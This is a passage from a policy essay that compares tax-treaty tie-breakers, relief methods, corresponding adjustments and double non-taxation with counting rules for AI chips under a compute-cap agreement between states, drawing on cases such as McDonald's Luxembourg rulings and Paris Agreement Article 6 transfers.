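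Still, the new company rule is easier to defend when disagreement harms a company that may have created the problem. When two states dispute a count of chips, they bear the consequences themselves, and one of them may have done nothing to cause the dispute. An ordered test that settles the ordinary cases and leaves only the rest to mutual agreement therefore looks like a better starting point for a compute agreement.

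### An ordered test for chips

The draft treaty and the verification papers contain no tie-breaker. A compute agreement could use the same form as the rule for individuals, with facts about chips in place of facts about a person's life.

1. **Site.** A chip counts only for the state on whose territory it is.
2. **Control.** If the site test gives no state or more than one, the chip counts only for the state from which people can in fact operate the cluster and shut it down.
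3. **Incorporation.** If control is in both states or in neither, the chip counts only for the state where its owner is incorporated.
4. **Agreement.** If that also fails, the competent authorities of the states concerned decide.

Site comes first because inspectors can check it with a visit. Finding out who controls a cluster takes more work and some cooperation from the company. Incorporation is easy to verify, but a company can easily choose where to incorporate, and the old commentary on companies refused to rely on a "purely formal criterion like registration" for that reason. Incorporation therefore belongs near the end, as nationality does in the rules for individuals.

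The site test alone decides which state counts the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that O's company has in H. H counts all of it, O counts none, and U has no claim even though its developer does the computing. This removes the double count but leaves H 30,000 chips over its cap.

O has room for those 30,000 chips, but a tie-breaker can't assign it part of the cluster. Only a negotiated split could do that, and this rule never sends the case to the authorities. H must therefore have 30,000 chips taken out of use or sent abroad. Shipping them to O would bring H down to 250,000 and O up to 950,000 without destroying anything, but to correct an accounting result, the developer would lose 30 per cent of a cluster whose value depends partly on having its chips close together.

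Reversing the order would not remove the problem. If the control test came first and O's company ran the cluster from its headquarters, O would have to give up 20,000 chips. That is fewer than 30,000, but only because of where the two caps are set. With different caps, the site test could require giving up fewer chips.

A state that loses a tax tie-breaker can no longer tax the person as a resident, but it can usually still tax some of the income that arises on its territory. A chip agreement would have no similar provision unless the negotiators added one, so the losing state would count none of the chips in the cluster.

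The site test also gives O's companies a way around O's cap. They can fill it at home and then build in any country with room under its own cap, and none of those chips count for O. A small state with a generous cap and little use for it could host them for profit. If the parties care about how much computing power O's companies control, they would need a separate limit on ownership, like the company-wide percentages in the Diffusion Rule. No ordering of the tests can protect both O's cap and H's, because each chip counts only once.

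### Chips in transit

Suppose 30,000 chips leave H by ship on 30 June and come back on 2 July. If the agreement counts chips on 30 June, H reports 250,000, exactly its cap. Smallwood's trustees tried something very similar, and the judges' objection to the snapshot applies here too, so the parties should count chips over a period.

Averaging the count over the quarter would defeat that trick. Removing 30,000 chips for two days out of 91 lowers H's average by only about 660, to roughly 279,340, which is clearly over the cap. But an average would also allow something worse, because H could hold 200,000 chips for half the quarter and 300,000 for the other half, average 250,000, and do its largest training run in the second half. Using each state's peak instead would catch that, but it would count chips twice whenever they moved permanently from one state to another during the quarter.

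Chips at sea must also be counted in some state's total. They aren't in a data centre, and the ship may be in a third country's port. The control test doesn't help, because nobody can operate chips in crates. The incorporation test may give an answer, but the buyer and seller could write their contract to transfer ownership whenever it suits them. A supplementary rule would work better than any of the four tests. It would keep a chip in the sending state's total until the receiving state registers its arrival. The notice and approval that Scher and colleagues require for transfers would supply the dates. The sending state would have a good reason to chase a late shipment, since any chips that disappeared on the way would stay in its total.

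### Disputed territory

If two states claim the land a data centre stands on, applying the site test requires deciding whose territory it is. Inspectors may know the building's position to the metre and still be unable to say which state it is in.

The drafters could assign each site to the government that administers the land in practice, since that government can let inspectors in and cut the power. They could add that counting a chip does not affect any claim to territory. The rival claimant might still refuse to sign, because every published total would show the other government in charge. Beijing would probably object to a separate total for Taiwan for this reason.

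The later steps run into the same problem. The people who hold the controls may be on the site, which again raises the question of whose territory it is in. The owner may be a company registered with a government that the other side does not recognise. The case would then go to the two governments, which are unlikely to agree.

Their incentives may also be the reverse of H's and O's. A government with a territorial claim may want to count the chips to support it, even though they would use up some of its cap. Both states would then want to count the chips, whereas neither H nor O does. A government with no territorial ambitions could put its own chips on contested land, expecting the dispute to keep them out of every state's total for years.

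### At sea and in orbit

A floating data centre in a coastal state's territorial waters counts for that state under the site test. Once it sails onto the high seas, it is outside any state's territory, and the control test applies. That test may work well if an operator on land can shut down the ship's chips remotely. If only the crew can control the chips, the controls are also outside any state's territory.

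The treaty between Britain and Mauritius covers a similar case. When a shipping business has its effective management aboard a ship, the treaty treats that management as located in the state of the ship's home harbour or, if there is none, the state where the ship's operator is resident. Chip negotiators could adopt the same two steps. A home harbour is a better test than the flag because owners can register ships in countries they have little to do with, and a state with unused room under its cap could offer its flag to any data centre that wanted it. A home harbour should at least be a place the ship regularly uses, though an owner could arrange that too if enough chips were involved.

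A data centre in orbit has no home harbour. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty leaves jurisdiction over an object in space with the state that registered it. That test would be easy to apply, but it again depends on registration. The control test would mean finding the people who send the satellite its commands. They might work in one country, use ground stations in several others, and be able to hand over to a team elsewhere within minutes, whereas Gould's companies had to maintain an office in Neuchâtel. The parties could treat control as located wherever it was exercised for most of the past year, much as officials judge a person's habitual abode, and require operators to keep command logs that inspectors can check.

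### One training run in two states

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 60,000 chips in H and 40,000 in a neighbouring state, J. The site test counts each chip once, 60,000 in H and 40,000 in J. But neither state's total shows that a single run is using all 100,000 chips, which is what a government worried about dangerous training would most want to know.

If the agreement assigns runs or whole clusters instead of individual chips, the site test gives two states, so the control test applies. The control test suits this case best, because even a widely spread run usually has one team that decides when to start, change or stop it. If that team is in U, the run is assigned to U, even though U has no chips.

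The company could respond by dividing the controls, requiring an engineer in H and another in J to approve every important step so that neither could run the training alone. In Haworth, Newey pointed out that the ordinary English test of a company's residence can find central management in two countries, whereas the effective management test must produce one answer to work as a tie-breaker. A control test for chips would also have to produce one answer, so inspectors would need to find out who gives the two engineers their instructions.

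Even then they might reach different answers from the same evidence. Say that a team in H approves each shutdown but follows a plan drawn up by O's company at its headquarters. On Patten's reasoning in Smallwood, control is in H if the team really could refuse. On Newey's reasoning, it is probably in O, because the company's executives wrote the plan there. If the team approves everything without reading it, Bywater also supports placing control in O. A test based on daily operations, like the one in Swiss law, could place it in H. The drafters would have to say which level of decision counts, and companies would then know which decisions to move.

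The tests won't settle some cases, such as when two companies from different states own a cluster jointly and share its controls. Under a rule like the one for companies since 2017, both states would then count the chips until they agreed. In the original example, this would put pressure on both to agree, since both would be over their caps. But if O's cap were 1,100,000, O could count the whole cluster and still have room for 80,000 more chips. O could then wait indefinitely, while H would have to give way or start switching chips off.

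## Relief by exemption, credit and corresponding adjustment

A tie-breaker assigns a dual resident, or a cluster, to one state and ends the other state's claim to be its home. Most double taxation needs a milder remedy, because the taxpayer clearly resides in one state and earned the income in the other, and the treaty lets both tax it. The residence state must then give relief. Under exemption, it leaves the foreign income out of its own tax. Under credit, it taxes the income but subtracts the tax the source state has charged. As Lang explains, these relief rules apply to the residence state, not the source state.

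### Articles 23A and 23B

The OECD Model has separate articles for exemption and credit because its member countries differ on which they prefer. *Article 23 A* requires the residence state to exempt income that the source state may tax under the treaty. Its second paragraph provides a credit instead for dividends and interest, which both states may tax. The third lets the residence state take exempt income into account when it sets the tax on the taxpayer's other income, and the fourth withdraws the exemption in some cases where the income would otherwise go untaxed. Under *Article 23 B*, the residence state taxes the foreign income and deducts the source state's tax from its own, up to the part of its own tax that is "attributable" to that income.

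The third paragraph of Article 23A lets the home state count exempt foreign income when it sets the tax rate, which matters when rates rise with income. Suppose the home state taxes an income of 100,000 at 35 per cent and an income of 80,000 at 30 per cent. The taxpayer in our example earns 80,000 at home and 20,000 abroad. If the home state ignores the foreign income, it collects 30 per cent of 80,000, or 24,000. If it exempts the foreign income but still uses it to set the rate, it collects 35 per cent of 80,000, or 28,000. The *Commentary on Articles 23 A and 23 B* calls this second method exemption with progression.

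A simple example shows how the methods differ. A company resident in state R earns a profit of 100 in state S. S taxes it at 15 per cent and R at 25 per cent, so without relief the company pays 40. With exemption, R collects nothing and the company pays only S's 15. With an ordinary credit, R subtracts S's 15 from its own tax of 25 and collects 10. The company then pays 25 in total, the same as it would on a profit earned at home.

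If S instead charges 30 per cent, the company pays 55 without relief and 30 with exemption. It also pays 30 with an ordinary credit, because R deducts S's tax only up to the 25 that R itself charges on this profit, which leaves 5 of S's tax unrelieved.

A full credit has no such ceiling, so R would deduct all 30. If the company had no other income, R would have to pay the company 5. If the company had another profit of 100 at home, on which it owed 25 to R, R could subtract the 5 from that tax and collect 20. The company would then pay a total of 50 in tax on its two profits, instead of 55 under the ordinary credit.

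| Method | Total tax on the foreign profit, S charging 15% | Total tax, S charging 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | 40 | 55 |
| Exemption | 15 | 30 |
| Ordinary credit | 25 | 30 |
| Full credit | 25 | 25, if R gives up 5 of its tax on other income |

The ceiling protects R's revenue. Under a full credit, S could raise its rate to 50 per cent without increasing the company's total tax, because R would give up another 20 of its tax on the home profit to offset the increase.

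### Why some credits go unused

United States law has a ceiling of this kind, in a section of the tax code that Counsel Stack's *Limitation on credit* reproduces. In outline, the most a taxpayer can claim is:

US tax before the credit × (foreign taxable income ÷ worldwide taxable income)

If a company owes 50 in home tax on a worldwide income of 200, and half of that income is foreign, it can claim a foreign tax credit of at most 25. If it paid 30 in tax abroad, 5 is left as unused credit. In an example from the IRS, the US tax authority, someone who paid $1,000 in foreign tax against a limit of $700 has $300 of unused credit.

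A high foreign rate can leave credits unused, but so can a low one, because the two states may measure the income differently. The *Commentary* describes a lender that has borrowed the money it lends. Suppose it receives interest of 100 from S, which taxes the whole amount at 10 per cent, and pays interest of 90 on its own borrowing. Its home state taxes only the remaining 10, at 25 per cent, so the home tax is 2.50. The lender has paid 10 to S but can credit only 2.50 of that against its home tax.

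American taxpayers can generally treat unused foreign tax credits as tax paid in the previous year or in any of the next ten, according to the text in Athena Tax's *§904*. They must work out the credit limit separately for each of four categories of income, including passive income and foreign branch income, according to CustomsMobile's February 2026 copy of the statute. The IRS also requires separate carryovers for each category.

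Separate credit limits stop a taxpayer from pairing heavily taxed foreign income with lightly taxed foreign income to claim more credit. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 35 per cent and 100 in one that taxes it at 15 per cent, and its home rate is 25 per cent. If its home state pools all foreign income, the credit limit is 50, and the company can claim all 50 of the foreign tax. If the home state sets a limit for each country, the company can claim only 25 of the 35 paid in the first country and all 15 paid in the second, which leaves 10 uncredited.

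### What each method is good for

Exemption suits a government that wants its companies to compete abroad on equal terms with local firms. In the first example, the company pays S's 15 per cent, as its competitors in S do. Exemption is also less work for R, because R doesn't have to find out what S actually charged.

Credit suits a government that wants its residents to pay the same rate wherever they invest. It removes much of the reward for moving profits to a low-tax country. It also frustrates governments that lower their taxes to attract investment. If S cut its rate from 15 per cent to 5, the company would still pay 25 per cent in total, and R would collect the 10 points that S gave up.

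In a compute agreement, the corresponding choice is whether to count chips by location or by owner. With exemption, O ignores the chips that H counts and needs no records of its companies' foreign clusters. With credit, O has to count every chip its companies own worldwide, then deduct the ones H has counted. This takes much more paperwork, but O's government learns how much computing power its companies control.

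### The cluster under exemption and credit

O's companies own 1,020,000 H100-equivalents, including the 100,000 in H. Under exemption, O leaves out the cluster in H and reports 920,000. Under credit, O starts from 1,020,000, deducts 100,000 and also reports 920,000. The two methods give different tax bills because the two states charge different rates. A chip count has no rate, so both methods give the same total whenever H and O agree on the size of the cluster.

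Exemption with progression is also useful here. An agreement might require stricter inspections in any state whose companies own more than a million units. O would report 920,000 units against its cap but still face the stricter inspections, because its companies own 1,020,000. This would partly address the worry that O's companies could avoid scrutiny by building abroad.

Both methods so far leave H with the whole cluster, which puts it 30,000 units over its cap. The way tax treaties divide the tax on dividends could avoid this. When a subsidiary pays a dividend to its foreign parent company, the Model limits the tax charged by the subsidiary's state to 5 per cent of the dividend. The parent's state can then tax the dividend at its own rate, with a credit for the tax already paid. If the dividend is 100 and the parent's state has a rate of 25 per cent, the subsidiary's state gets 5 and the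 parent's state gets 20.

An agreement could similarly limit a host to counting 60 per cent of a foreign-owned cluster. O would count the whole cluster and deduct H's 60,000. This gives the 60/40 split that keeps both states within their caps, without officials having to negotiate it. But negotiators would have to fix the percentage years in advance. If H had 200,000 other units instead of 180,000, counting 60 per cent of the cluster would put it 10,000 over its cap.

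The rules must also let only one state deduct a given cluster. If O deducts what H has counted while H deducts what O has counted, neither total includes the cluster. The 2017 wording of the OECD articles, which the study site Buffl reproduces, avoids a similar problem by requiring no relief for tax that the other state may charge solely because it treats the income as its own resident's. For chips, O would have to deduct only what H counts as host, not what H counts because it claims O's company as its own.

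### When the two states use different units

Suppose the cluster consists of 50,000 new chips. O compares their speed with an H100's in one kind of arithmetic and rates each chip at 2, for a total of 100,000. H tests them in another kind of arithmetic, where the new chips do better, rates each at 2.4 and gets 120,000. If H instead gives weight to memory speed, where the new chips do worse, it rates each at 1.6 and gets 80,000. The totals differ even though the inspectors agree about every serial number and nobody is cheating.

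Tax offices have the same difficulty. In an example from the *Commentary*, a taxpayer earns 100 at home and 100 abroad, and the home state allows 20 in general deductions and 30 in personal allowances, leaving 150 to tax. The home state could treat 100, 90 or 75 of the 150 as foreign and exempt it, depending on how it spreads the deductions and allowances, and would then tax the remaining 50, 60 or 75. OECD countries' practices varied so much that the Model lets each state use its own method.

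With credit, the result depends on whether O's deduction has a ceiling. The ceiling here is O's own measurement of the cluster, 100,000.

| H's measurement of the cluster | H's total | O's total, exemption | O's total, credit with ceiling | O's total, credit without ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 300,000 | 920,000 | 920,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 280,000 | 920,000 | 920,000 | 920,000 |
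| 80,000 | 260,000 | 920,000 | 940,000 | 940,000 |

If H measures the cluster at 120,000 units and O deducts all of them, O reports 900,000, although its companies have 920,000 units outside the cluster by O's own measure. O could then install 100,000 more units at home before reaching its cap, when it should be able to install only 80,000. With the ceiling, O deducts 100,000 and reports 920,000.

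The case for the ceiling is weaker when H is short of room under its cap. Without the ceiling, the two states' totals add up to 1,200,000, which is right by O's measure, and with it they add up to 1,220,000. H's generous measurement uses up 20,000 of H's own room, so one could argue that O should gain the same amount. But if H's cap were 500,000, H could measure the cluster at 200,000 and still have room to spare, and without the ceiling O would report 820,000. H would have transferred its spare allowance to O without anybody else's agreement, and might well have charged for it.

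If O measures the cluster at 100,000 and H measures it at 80,000, credit lets O deduct 80,000 and leaves 20,000 in O's total. That 20,000 is computing power that O's measure includes and H's leaves out, not a particular set of chips. Under exemption O would remove the whole cluster, and the 20,000 would be in neither total. When the host measures low, credit therefore tends to count too much and exemption too little. I think overcounting is the safer mistake for an agreement meant to limit computing power, though O will resent losing a quarter of its remaining room because another government chose a different test.

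Carrying forward unused credit and pooling ceilings, both features of American law, need care here. Carrying credit forward makes sense for tax because the taxpayer actually paid the money. H's extra 20,000 is only a larger measurement, so if O could save it for next year, O could have 20,000 real units too many. Pooling is also risky. If O's companies had a second cluster in J that O measured at 100,000 and J at 80,000, a pooled ceiling of 200,000 would let H's high figure offset J's low one, and O would deduct all 200,000. A ceiling for each cluster would keep 20,000 in O's total.

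The better remedy is a common table that gives every chip model a fixed value. Chip negotiators would have fewer existing rules to reconcile than tax negotiators, who could hardly agree on one definition of taxable income because each country already had a tax code with its own deductions. They would still need somebody to rate new models quickly, and the ceiling would apply in the months before a rating was ready.

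States may also put the same chips in different categories. An agreement might have one cap for chips that train models and another for chips that run them, and leave the definitions to national law. H might then count the cluster as training chips while O's law puts it in the other category. United Nations (2014) notes that the OECD gives precedence to the source state's classification under its own law. Under that approach, O would deduct the cluster from its total even though H had counted it in a different category. If the two governments disagreed about what the developer was doing or what the agreement meant, O could dispute the deduction, and officials would have to negotiate.

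### Corresponding adjustments in tax

Exemption and credit help a single taxpayer that two states tax on the same income. When two companies in a group pay tax on the same profit, the OECD's *Article 9* provides a separate remedy. If one state raises its company's taxable profit to what independent companies would have earned, and the other state has already taxed that profit, the other state must make "an appropriate adjustment" to its own tax.

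In the machine sale between sister companies, A's tax office raised the price from 60 to 80, so the two states together taxed 20 more than the group had earned. A corresponding adjustment removes this excess by lowering the profit taxed in B from 40 to 20. The *Commentary on Article 9* lets B make the adjustment by reopening its company's tax assessment or by giving credit for the tax paid in A.

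B does not have to accept A's price. Before November 2025, the commentary required B to make an adjustment only if it accepted A's correction in principle and in amount. The OECD now says that the adjustment is due "to the extent that" B considers the new figure correct. If B thinks the machine was worth 70, it lowers its figure by 10 and taxes 30, which leaves 10 taxed twice while the two states consult. Some requests fail outright. *Transfer pricing corresponding adjustments as of right* (Kluwer Tax Blog, 2025) describes a dispute in which Sweden's tax authority refused relief to a parent company for interest that its Norwegian subsidiary could not deduct.

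Tax offices also have to decide how to respond when the other state uses a rougher measure. The OECD has a simplified method for pricing some transactions, and a state that doesn't use it may still adjust its own figure to match if the outcome seems acceptable. Where two states agree to do this regularly, the OECD recommends that the adjusting state be able to check that the other has applied the method correctly. If H estimated a cluster's size from its electricity use, O could likewise accept the estimate when it looks reasonable and keep the right to see the meter readings.

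Article 9(2) requires a state to lower its figure after the other state has raised its own, but it does not require a state to raise its figure after the other has lowered its own. This gap hardly matters for tax, because tax offices will usually raise their figures without being required to. It would matter a great deal for chips. If H lowered its share of a divided cluster by 10,000 units, O would have no reason to add them to its own share, because they would count against its cap. A rule for chips would therefore have to require adjustments in both directions.

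### Corresponding adjustments for emissions

Under Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, one country can pay for a project in another, such as a solar plant, and count the reduction in greenhouse gas emissions towards its own national target. The country hosting the project must then stop claiming that reduction. Climate Focus's *Corresponding Adjustments* explains that this adjustment prevents two countries from counting one reduction towards both of their targets.

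Suppose a seller emits 100 million tonnes, after a project that cut its emissions by 5 million, and a buyer emits 200 million. The buyer acquires the reduction, subtracts 5 million and reports 195 million. If the seller still reported 100 million, the two reports would total 295 million, although actual emissions were 300 million. The seller therefore adds the same 5 million and reports 105 million, which brings the total to 300 million.

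The seller also agrees to the adjustment beforehand. OECD/IEA's *The birth of an ITMO* (2022), a paper on how an emissions reduction becomes tradable between governments, describes authorisation as the step that triggers both the adjustment and the duty to report it. A seller can authorise only some of its reductions. allAfrica's *Is Article 6 Delivering Climate Finance?* (2026) reports that Tunisia sold part of the reductions from renewable energy projects through a Japanese scheme and kept the rest for its own target.

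Outside experts then review the reports. According to Carbon Market Watch's *What the first Article 6.2 review tells us about transparency and accountability* (2026), they compare a country's initial report with the official requirements, its two-yearly report and its partners' reports. The comparison with partners' reports should show when a seller has forgotten to add what the buyer has subtracted.

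### How the emissions rules have worked

The system is still small. The United Nations climate secretariat's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (UNFCCC, 2025) recorded 39 cooperative arrangements, 17 initial reports and 14 authorisations by the end of October 2025. The first review, a year earlier, covered six countries: Ghana, Guyana, Suriname, Switzerland, Thailand and Vanuatu.

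By the time the secretariat wrote, reviewers had finished reports on all the countries under review except Suriname. They found inconsistencies with the reporting requirements, including in how countries described their method for applying corresponding adjustments. Three countries needed help to reduce the risk of reporting differently from their partners. According to Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026), UN teams had found inconsistencies in every review by June 2026.

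These problems may be less serious than they sound. Many of those in the first round were incomplete explanations, some of them about human rights or environmental effects, which do not prove that two countries claimed the same tonne. But the system for detecting such double claims was also incomplete. The secretariat had built a first tool to check whether submissions had the right structure and content, but its automated search for inconsistencies in the substance of the data was only about to begin. The secretariat also lacked the money to finish the central reporting platform.

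Mayer Brown's *COP30 Approves Key Decisions On Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms* (2025) reports that governments at the November 2025 climate summit expressed concern about the state of the registries and tracking systems and asked the secretariat to hold a "non-punitive" dialogue about the recurring errors. A year later, governments were still arguing about who should pay for registries and reviews. allAfrica's *Les négociations sur les mécanismes de coopération carbone en quête de consensus* (2026) says developing countries feared that new contributions would make it harder for them to take part.

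The first version of an international registry for countries without their own was launched on 17 November 2026. According to Báo Mới's *Ra mắt hệ thống đăng ký quốc tế theo Điều 6.2* (2026), countries will join in stages, starting with a workshop in early 2027, and later versions will link to national registries.

A perfect registry would not correct a wrong quantity. UA.News' *COP31 draft calls for review of UN carbon market rules* relays a 2024 finding that projects distributing cleaner cookstoves may have received about ten times as many credits as they deserved. If a project that saved half a million tonnes gets credit for 5 million, the seller can add 5 million and the buyer subtract 5 million, and the entries will match. A seller with a demanding target would have to make up the other 4.5 million tonnes elsewhere, but one with an easy target could absorb them while the buyer emitted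 more. Similarly, if H had spare room under its cap, it could overstate the size of the cluster and let O subtract too much.

### Which adjustment is closer to counting chips

The Paris adjustment is a closer model for counting chips than the tax adjustment. It changes two national totals by the same quantity, and each total has its own target, just as H's and O's chip totals each have a cap. A tax adjustment changes the profit that two companies declare. It starts when one state unilaterally corrects that profit, and it depends on whether the other state agrees with the correction.

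For the cluster, H would first count every chip on its territory. The two governments could then authorise a transfer of 40,000 units, which H would subtract and O would add. This would produce the same 60/40 split without moving any chips. Because O takes on the addition, it would be in the seller's position and might want payment from H or from the company that owns the cluster.

Both states would need to enter the same figure for the transfer. If H measured the cluster at 120,000 units, it would have to transfer 50,000 to meet its cap. If O then remeasured those chips by its own method, it would add only about 41,700, leaving some 8,300 units out of both reports.

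Chips should be easier to handle than emissions in one respect, because inspectors can count the chips in a building, whereas the size of an emission reduction depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the project. But chips are also harder to handle, because the Paris procedure depends on a willing seller. If O refuses to take any of the cluster, H has nobody to transfer it to. And if an inspection later shows that one of the authorised figures was wrong, the two states face the same problem as in Article 9(2), where one state has changed its number and the other must decide whether to follow.

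Climate negotiators adopted their detailed rules in 2021 but had a first version of the shared registry only five years later. Chip negotiators would do better to have the register running before the first transfer, so that when H subtracts 40,000 units, somebody can check on the same day whether O has added them.

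## Income that no state taxes and chips that no state counts

A shared register can reveal a transfer that only one government has recorded, but not chips that neither has recorded. Tax treaties can similarly result in neither state taxing some income, usually because of the exemption method. Tax lawyers call this double non-taxation.

The OECD's commentary explains that the residence state must exempt income that the source state "may" tax, even if the source state does not tax it. If the source state has no tax on that kind of income, or its officials make a mistake or miss a deadline, the income goes untaxed. Some governments want this result because it preserves the tax holidays they offer to foreign investors. But income can also go untaxed because the two states read their treaty differently and each concludes that the other has the right to tax it.

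### Why neither state taxed McDonald's European royalties

According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2019/1252* (2018), McDonald's Europe Franchising, a company resident in Luxembourg, bought into the group's European franchise rights and assigned them to its own branch in Oak Brook, Illinois. A second branch, in Geneva, licensed the rights across Europe and collected the royalties. The Geneva branch kept enough to cover its costs and a mark-up, and sent the rest to the American branch. The American branch had no employees, but McDonald's Corporation lent it a part-time manager for between $10,000 and $20,000 a year.

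In March 2009 Luxembourg's tax administration agreed to exempt the profits of both branches. The company had to prove every year that it had declared them in the United States and Switzerland and that they were subject to tax there. In July its tax adviser asked for a new ruling, with an argument in four steps:

1. The United States taxes a foreign company's business income only if the company has a trade or business there, and the branch did too little to qualify. For the same reason, it was not a permanent establishment under US law. A permanent establishment is the treaty term for a fixed place through which a company carries on business abroad.
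2. The treaty between Luxembourg and the United States does not define "business", so each state uses its own law when it applies the treaty.
3. Under Luxembourg law, owning the franchise rights and bearing their risks was a business. From Luxembourg's side, the company therefore had a permanent establishment in Illinois.
4. The treaty requires Luxembourg to exempt profits that "may be taxed" in the United States, whether or not the United States taxes them.

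Luxembourg agreed in September and dropped the demand for proof in its new ruling. It then taxed corporate profit at 28.80 per cent, so it gave up 28.80 in tax on every 100 of profit in the American branch. The US tax authority audited the branch's returns for 2009 and 2010 and confirmed them without changes in 2014.

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2015, after a coalition of trade unions sent it information. It suspected state aid, an advantage that a government gives to selected companies and that EU law restricts. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, said that the purpose of tax treaties was "not to justify double non-taxation", as Tax Adviser reported. The Commission's initial view was that the treaty did not allow the United States to tax these profits, so they were not profits that the United States "may" tax, and that Luxembourg knew this.

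Luxembourg replied that a treaty divides taxing rights permanently, and that it could not take back a right just because the United States had chosen not to use its own. It also denied knowing the American position in 2009, saying that a private adviser's opinion was not a decision by the US authorities. It argued that the tax was only deferred, because the United States would tax the profits when the company sent them home.

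In September 2018 the Commission decided in Luxembourg's favour. It distinguished two kinds of disagreement between states. In a conflict of qualification, the two states' domestic laws lead them to apply different articles of the treaty, and the residence state must follow the source state's view. If the source state concludes that the treaty bars it from taxing, the residence state doesn't have to exempt the income. In a difference of interpretation, the states read the same provision differently, and the residence state can keep to its own reading. The Commission treated the case as a difference of interpretation because both states were applying the article on permanent establishments. It also examined 25 other Luxembourg rulings and found that the tax administration had treated other companies the same way.

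The distinction is less clear than the decision suggests. The OECD's commentary treats disagreements that come from domestic law as conflicts of qualification, and the two meanings of "business" came from domestic law. On that view, Luxembourg should have followed the American conclusion and taxed the royalties. But the Commission had the burden of proof, and it concluded only that nobody had established that Luxembourg misapplied the treaty.

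### Repairs to the treaties

The OECD added a remedy to its Model in 2000. Article 23A(4) withdraws the exemption when the source state applies the treaty "to exempt such income or capital from tax". The treaty between Luxembourg and the United States dates from 1996 and has no such clause.

*Inclusion of Article 23A (4) of the OECD Model in Article 23A* (UN Committee of Experts on International Cooperation in Tax Matters, 2011) gives the example of a subcontractor from state A that works on seven building sites in state B. Each site lasts less than six months, but together they last 14 months. The treaty between A and B lets B tax a building site only if it lasts more than six months. B looks at each site separately and decides that it can't tax any of them. A adds the sites together, decides that B can tax the profit, and exempts it, so neither state taxes it. Article 23A(4) would let A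 tax the profit because B has interpreted the treaty as preventing it from doing so.

The committee's members disagreed about adopting the clause. Opponents argued that some developing countries deliberately accept double non-taxation to attract investment. They also objected that the residence state could take over the source state's taxing rights by disagreeing with it, without any negotiation. They added that such cases were rare and that very few countries had put the clause in their treaties. Supporters answered that a country could attract investment better through an agreed division of taxing rights than through unforeseen mismatches. According to a later United Nations paper, members nonetheless accepted that a source state should not insist on non-taxation that arises in "an arbitrary and unpredictable manner".

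The clause does not apply if the source state thinks the treaty lets it tax the income but its domestic law does not tax it. This limit might have mattered for McDonald's. Luxembourg said that the branch escaped American tax because of US domestic law, while the company's adviser had said that there was no permanent establishment under the treaty either. Even if the treaty had included the clause, the company could have argued that it did not apply.

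A subject-to-tax clause avoids that argument by giving relief only if the other state actually taxes the income. The OECD suggests this for some income from third countries, and Luxembourg's first ruling contained a similar condition. But the residence state then has to check foreign tax bills, which is normally unnecessary under the exemption method. It may also collect tax that the source state deliberately gave up.

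Luxembourg later chose something in between. Its finance ministry said in *Luxembourg comments on the Commission's decision in the McDonald's case* (2018) that a bill it had put before parliament would prevent such situations. Under the resulting rule, described in EY's *Luxembourg Tax Authority clarifies application of new foreign permanent establishment definition* (2019), if a treaty lacks a clause like Article 23A(4), a company must attach to its tax return a confirmation that the other state recognises its branch. The other state need not tax the branch. International Tax Review's *Luxembourg’s tax authority seeks verification of permanent establishments* says that any official document will do, such as a tax assessment, but that without one Luxembourg treats the branch as non-existent. McDonald's Europe Franchising could hardly have produced such a document for Oak Brook, since its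 own adviser had argued that no permanent establishment existed under US law.

The OECD also changed the preamble of its Model. In *Articles of the Model Convention* (2017), the two states declare that they want to eliminate double taxation "without creating opportunities for non-taxation" through evasion or avoidance. A court can use this to choose between two readings of a treaty. But the preamble doesn't specify which state should tax the income, and it is little help when two governments have misunderstood each other.

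### Rules with a fallback

Hybrid-mismatch rules deal with payments and companies that two states classify differently. Suppose a company in state P pays 100 to a sister company in state Q. P treats the payment as interest and lets the payer deduct it from taxable profit, while Q treats it as a dividend and exempts it, so neither state taxes the 100.

Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Measures Against Tax Avoidance*, P must refuse the deduction, and if it doesn't, Q must tax the 100. When two states allow a deduction for the same cost, the investor's state must refuse it first, and the payer's state refuses it only if the investor's state has not. This order prevents the 100 from going untaxed, and it also prevents the double taxation that would occur if both P and Q responded.

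Another paragraph covers branches that are disregarded by the state where they are located. The company's home state must then tax the branch's income, unless a treaty with a country outside the EU requires an exemption. The exception fits McDonald's almost exactly, because Luxembourg read its treaty with the United States as requiring one. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2017/952* (2017), adjustments should in principle not affect how treaties divide taxing rights. Luxembourg reaches the same income by demanding confirmation, which changes what counts as a branch.

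The global minimum tax gives more states a turn to collect, in a set order. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims for a tax rate of 15 per cent in every country where they operate. If a group earns 100 in state S and pays 5 in tax there, the tax is 10 short, leaving aside an allowance for payroll and physical assets. S can collect the 10 first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the state of the group's ultimate parent company can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If that state has not adopted the rule, the right passes to states with parent companies further down the ownership chain. Other states where the group operates can collect any remainder under the undertaxed profits rule, in proportion to the group's employees and physical assets there.

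In January 2026 the 147 countries and territories that run the system with the OECD changed this order for groups with US parents. Their "side-by-side" package exempts these groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). RSM reports that the exemption applies to fiscal years from 1 January 2026 and that only the United States qualified when the OECD announced it. Each country must also adopt the exemption, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *OECD releases "Side-by-Side" Administrative Guidance Package* (2026).

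For a US group in the example, S can still collect the 10. If S declines, no other state can collect it under the two later rules. The United States may tax the profit under its own law, but that law wasn't designed to collect exactly the missing 10. The exemption therefore removes the later steps for groups from the world's largest economy and relies on US law to produce a similar result.

### When states want to count chips

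H and O could both leave out the cluster in H without lying, much as A and B did with the building sites. Suppose a compute agreement covers only clusters of at least 15,000 H100-equivalents, and O's company has spread its 100,000 over seven buildings, with about 14,300 in each. H treats each building as a separate cluster, so it registers none. O treats the seven buildings as one cluster that H has to count, so it leaves them out too. The agreement's wording allows both readings, and a cap gives each government a reason to prefer the one that keeps the chips out of its own total.

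Tax authorities usually have the opposite motive. If the cluster earned a profit of $500 million and H taxed companies at 20 per cent, H would gain $100 million by claiming that profit, and O would want its share too. Tax offices have a reason to look for overlooked income because it is lost revenue. Luxembourg's rulings show that a government may give up tax on some income, perhaps to keep a company in the country, but few governments can afford to give up tax on most of their tax base.

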